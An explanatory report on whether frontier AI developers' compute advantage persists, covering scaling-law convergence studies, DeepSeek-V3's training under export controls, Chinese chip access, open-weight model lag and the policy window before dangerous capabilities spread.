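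Neither measure shows how much the lead is worth. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, and a slightly better military system might win most engagements. But a company that uses a model to summarise invoices may gain nothing from a better one once its current model makes no mistakes. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models greatly cut the cost of a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

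### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will approach the performance of the best. They start from a published scaling law, which relates a language model's loss to the compute C used to train it:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Extra compute lowers only the first term, and halving that term takes about 90 times as much compute. A developer close to the floor of 1.7 therefore gains little from using far more compute.

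In their example, two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Their formula gives these results:

| Year | Ratio of spending | Gap in loss | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 6 months |
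| 3 | 46 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though one developer is soon spending hundreds of millions of dollars while the other still spends $1,000. The gap in time keeps growing, so the same model supports both the claim that the small developer is catching up and the claim that it is falling further behind.

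Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to close faster for people who only run models. They assume that the largest model a user can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year, until the user can afford the best model available. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had quickly narrowed the gap to the best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper's data on training were inconclusive, and the gap for models of a fixed size looked constant or growing.

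The argument depends on everyone having the same algorithms and learning from the same kind of data, and on loss tracking what people want from a model. Gundlach and colleagues are themselves unsure that it applies to reinforcement learning or to training on data generated by other models, because models trained in these ways can learn skills that are not in human text. Both methods are now central to frontier training, so this is a serious limit.

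*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that any measure with an upper bound, such as a test scored out of 100, eventually converges under these growth assumptions. Measures without a bound usually don't.

Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and another in 0.1%. Their accuracy per step differs by less than a percentage point, but if a task fails at the first mistake, the weaker model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps and the better one 693. A programmer who checks every step will hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to leave an agent alone all day will pay for the better model.

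Chess shows both outcomes. Any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so extra compute no longer helps against people, but it can still decide a match between two chess programs.

### Why leaders may gain more

The case for convergence is weaker if the leaders' algorithms improve faster than everyone else's. Some methods, such as transformers, seem to save more compute as training runs grow, so the largest developers benefit more from the same published idea. Fogelson and colleagues find that this advantage doesn't change which measures converge in the long run, because it has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's compute. It can, however, make convergence take much longer.

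Some efficiency gains also stay private. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Amazon and Meta design their own chips, and their teams probably pay less for these chips and get them earlier than outside customers do.

Utilisation gains are especially easy to keep private, because a company can use a better scheduler for years without releasing anything a rival could study. Some gains, such as those from full inference batches and Meta's method of recovering from failures, also need scale. But small teams often start with lower utilisation, so free software that fixes common problems can help them more.

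A large user base may be another advantage of scale. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by using feedback from their customers directly in reinforcement learning. A company that publishes its weights may never see how most people use its model.

### How much of the difference is compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression to estimate how much of the difference in language models' MMLU-Pro scores comes from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer, and factors particular to each model. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

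With the other factors held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to 69%. Shared progress over the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Among models from a single company, there was a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

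Compute matters most for the performance of the best models, while efficiency gains matter most for models trained with little compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in performance and the developer about 14%. At the frontier, compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the early leader, and 88% of that of GPT-4.5, the later one. Below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% (after correcting for guesses) fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small ones are included. This fits Pilz and colleagues' model, in which old capabilities come to require little compute while the largest budgets produce the new ones.

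The frontier result relies on outside estimates of compute for closed models, and the one for GPT-4.5 looks too high. It implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 5,000 times as much as Llama 2. The earlier example, with 60,000 H100s running for 120 days at an MFU of 40%, gives about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a sixteenth of that estimate and about 300 times Llama 2's compute. By the regression's estimate, even a 300-fold increase would explain about four fifths of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute was still the largest factor at the frontier.

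The study can't show the effect of utilisation, because it measures compute by the arithmetic that training required. If one company needs half as many GPUs as another to train a model because its MFU is twice as high, the study records the same compute for both. Better utilisation would appear only indirectly, as a larger training run than the company could otherwise have afforded. The data also leave out reasoning models, which now lead most benchmarks.

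### Export controls and DeepSeek-V3

China is the most important real-world test, because American export controls have limited its developers' access to chips since 2022, while its best models have stayed close to the frontier.

The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed on AI arithmetic but could send only about 200 gigabytes a second to the other GPUs in its node, compared with the H100's 450.

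In October 2023 the United States dropped the export rules' condition on the speed of links between chips, so the rules covered the H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for decoding. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

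The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (December 2024) describes how DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s despite their slow links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The engineers limited traffic between GPUs by sending each token to experts on at most four nodes. They ran communication and arithmetic at the same time, and reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for communication. They also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, the method with the heaviest traffic inside a node, and used 8-bit numbers for most multiplications.

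The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes staff, data and the compute behind the R1-series reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used in post-training. The figure therefore understates the cost of developing V3. For other developers, final training runs make up only a minority of research spending.

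DeepSeek got about as much computation per second from each GPU when training V3 as Meta did when training Llama 3.1 405B. V3's training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-FLOP formula. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, this comes to 343 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. The same method gives about 341 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for Llama, which took 30.84 million H100-hours.

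DeepSeek thus got as much useful arithmetic from an hour on a restricted chip as Meta got from an hour on an unrestricted one, partly because it used 8-bit numbers. Good engineering kept the restricted chips' slow links from delaying training much, but V3 took about a twelfth of the pre-training time of Meta's model mainly because its design needed about a twelfth of the arithmetic.

This is strong evidence that a skilled team can work around a limit on one property of a chip. It is weaker evidence that such a team can work around a limit on total compute, because the H800 had the H100's full speed for this work and DeepSeek had thousands of them. V3 was also well behind the frontier when it came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open models on a common index, finds that a closed model had reached V3's level 9.8 months earlier.

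### Chinese developers' access to chips in 2026

By late 2026, the United States had received 72% of the world's AI compute delivered since 2022, and China had received about 10%, according to Epoch AI.

China's access to Nvidia chips narrowed that autumn, both through direct shipments and through rentals abroad. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt put a special licensing agreement between the two governments in doubt. A new American rule restricts the rentals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

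Chinese companies say the chip shortage is holding them back. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. They expect the new rules to slow the development of Chinese models and to push companies towards domestic chips. Any effect on models will take time to appear, because those released in late 2026 were trained before the rules changed.

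### How far open-weight models lag

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is also a rough measure of China's lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight models' scores on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

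The lag depends on when it is measured as well as on the model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy chips that Moonshot can't, so access to compute doesn't explain this ranking. A company may keep its best models private, and closed developers may have reached these scores months before they released anything.

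The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months.

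Single tests can give a very different impression. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

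### Why the lag is a poor test of compute

If performance depended only on compute, and efficiency tripled every year, a country with a seventh of America's compute would be about 1.8 years behind. The measured lag is much shorter, but this doesn't show that compute hardly matters, partly because national totals are a poor guide to the compute used in individual training runs. Chinese developers may concentrate more of their chips on a few models, and some rented chips abroad.

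Followers can also build on work that others have paid for. They know from the leader's results which abilities are possible and can skip some failed experiments. Published papers, including DeepSeek's, describe methods that took a great deal of compute to find. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, so part of the follower's performance comes from the leader's training run. The lag can therefore be short because the leader had so much compute. If leaders stopped publishing methods and could prevent distillation, the lag might grow even if everyone's chips stayed the same.

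Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. Renting five eight-GPU nodes would cost about $2,600 a day at October's transaction price. That is cheap for a company but too expensive for most individuals, though they can pay someone else to run the model. Serving a large public takes far more GPUs. DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 in early 2025. A country could have models three months behind the frontier and still be unable to run enough copies to get the same economic or military benefit.

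### Who meets dangerous capabilities first

Based on their model, Pilz and colleagues argue that abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to design bioweapons probably need high performance, so the developers with the most compute will tend to reach them first. Others will follow as costs fall. Governments can therefore begin by requiring a few companies to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Before those capabilities spread, governments can prepare defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or using the strongest models to find and repair software flaws.

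Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window" and warn that it also lets a small group accumulate power. Fogelson and colleagues add that export controls may only delay a rival when a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if a better model exists. A lead in compute can matter for much longer where the outcome depends on being ahead of an opponent, as it may between attackers and defenders of a network.

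The main objection is that the window may be too short to be useful. In the original model, people use only what they can train themselves, but when one developer publishes its weights, everyone gets the capability at once. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against publishing the most advanced weights, but a rule in one country doesn't bind developers in another. In August 2026, only selected security partners had access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but by October it was the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber comparison.

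Studying a software repair can reveal the flaw it fixes before users have updated. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used repairs that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. In such cases, a defender's head start in finding flaws helps only if the repairs reach users quickly.

A few months' notice is still useful. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when a capability will be available without safeguards, since users can remove them from a downloaded model and nobody can recall it. Five months is long enough to fix many known software flaws. It is probably too short to pass a law or equip every DNA supplier with a screening system, so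 governments would have to start on those before any laboratory reports the capability.
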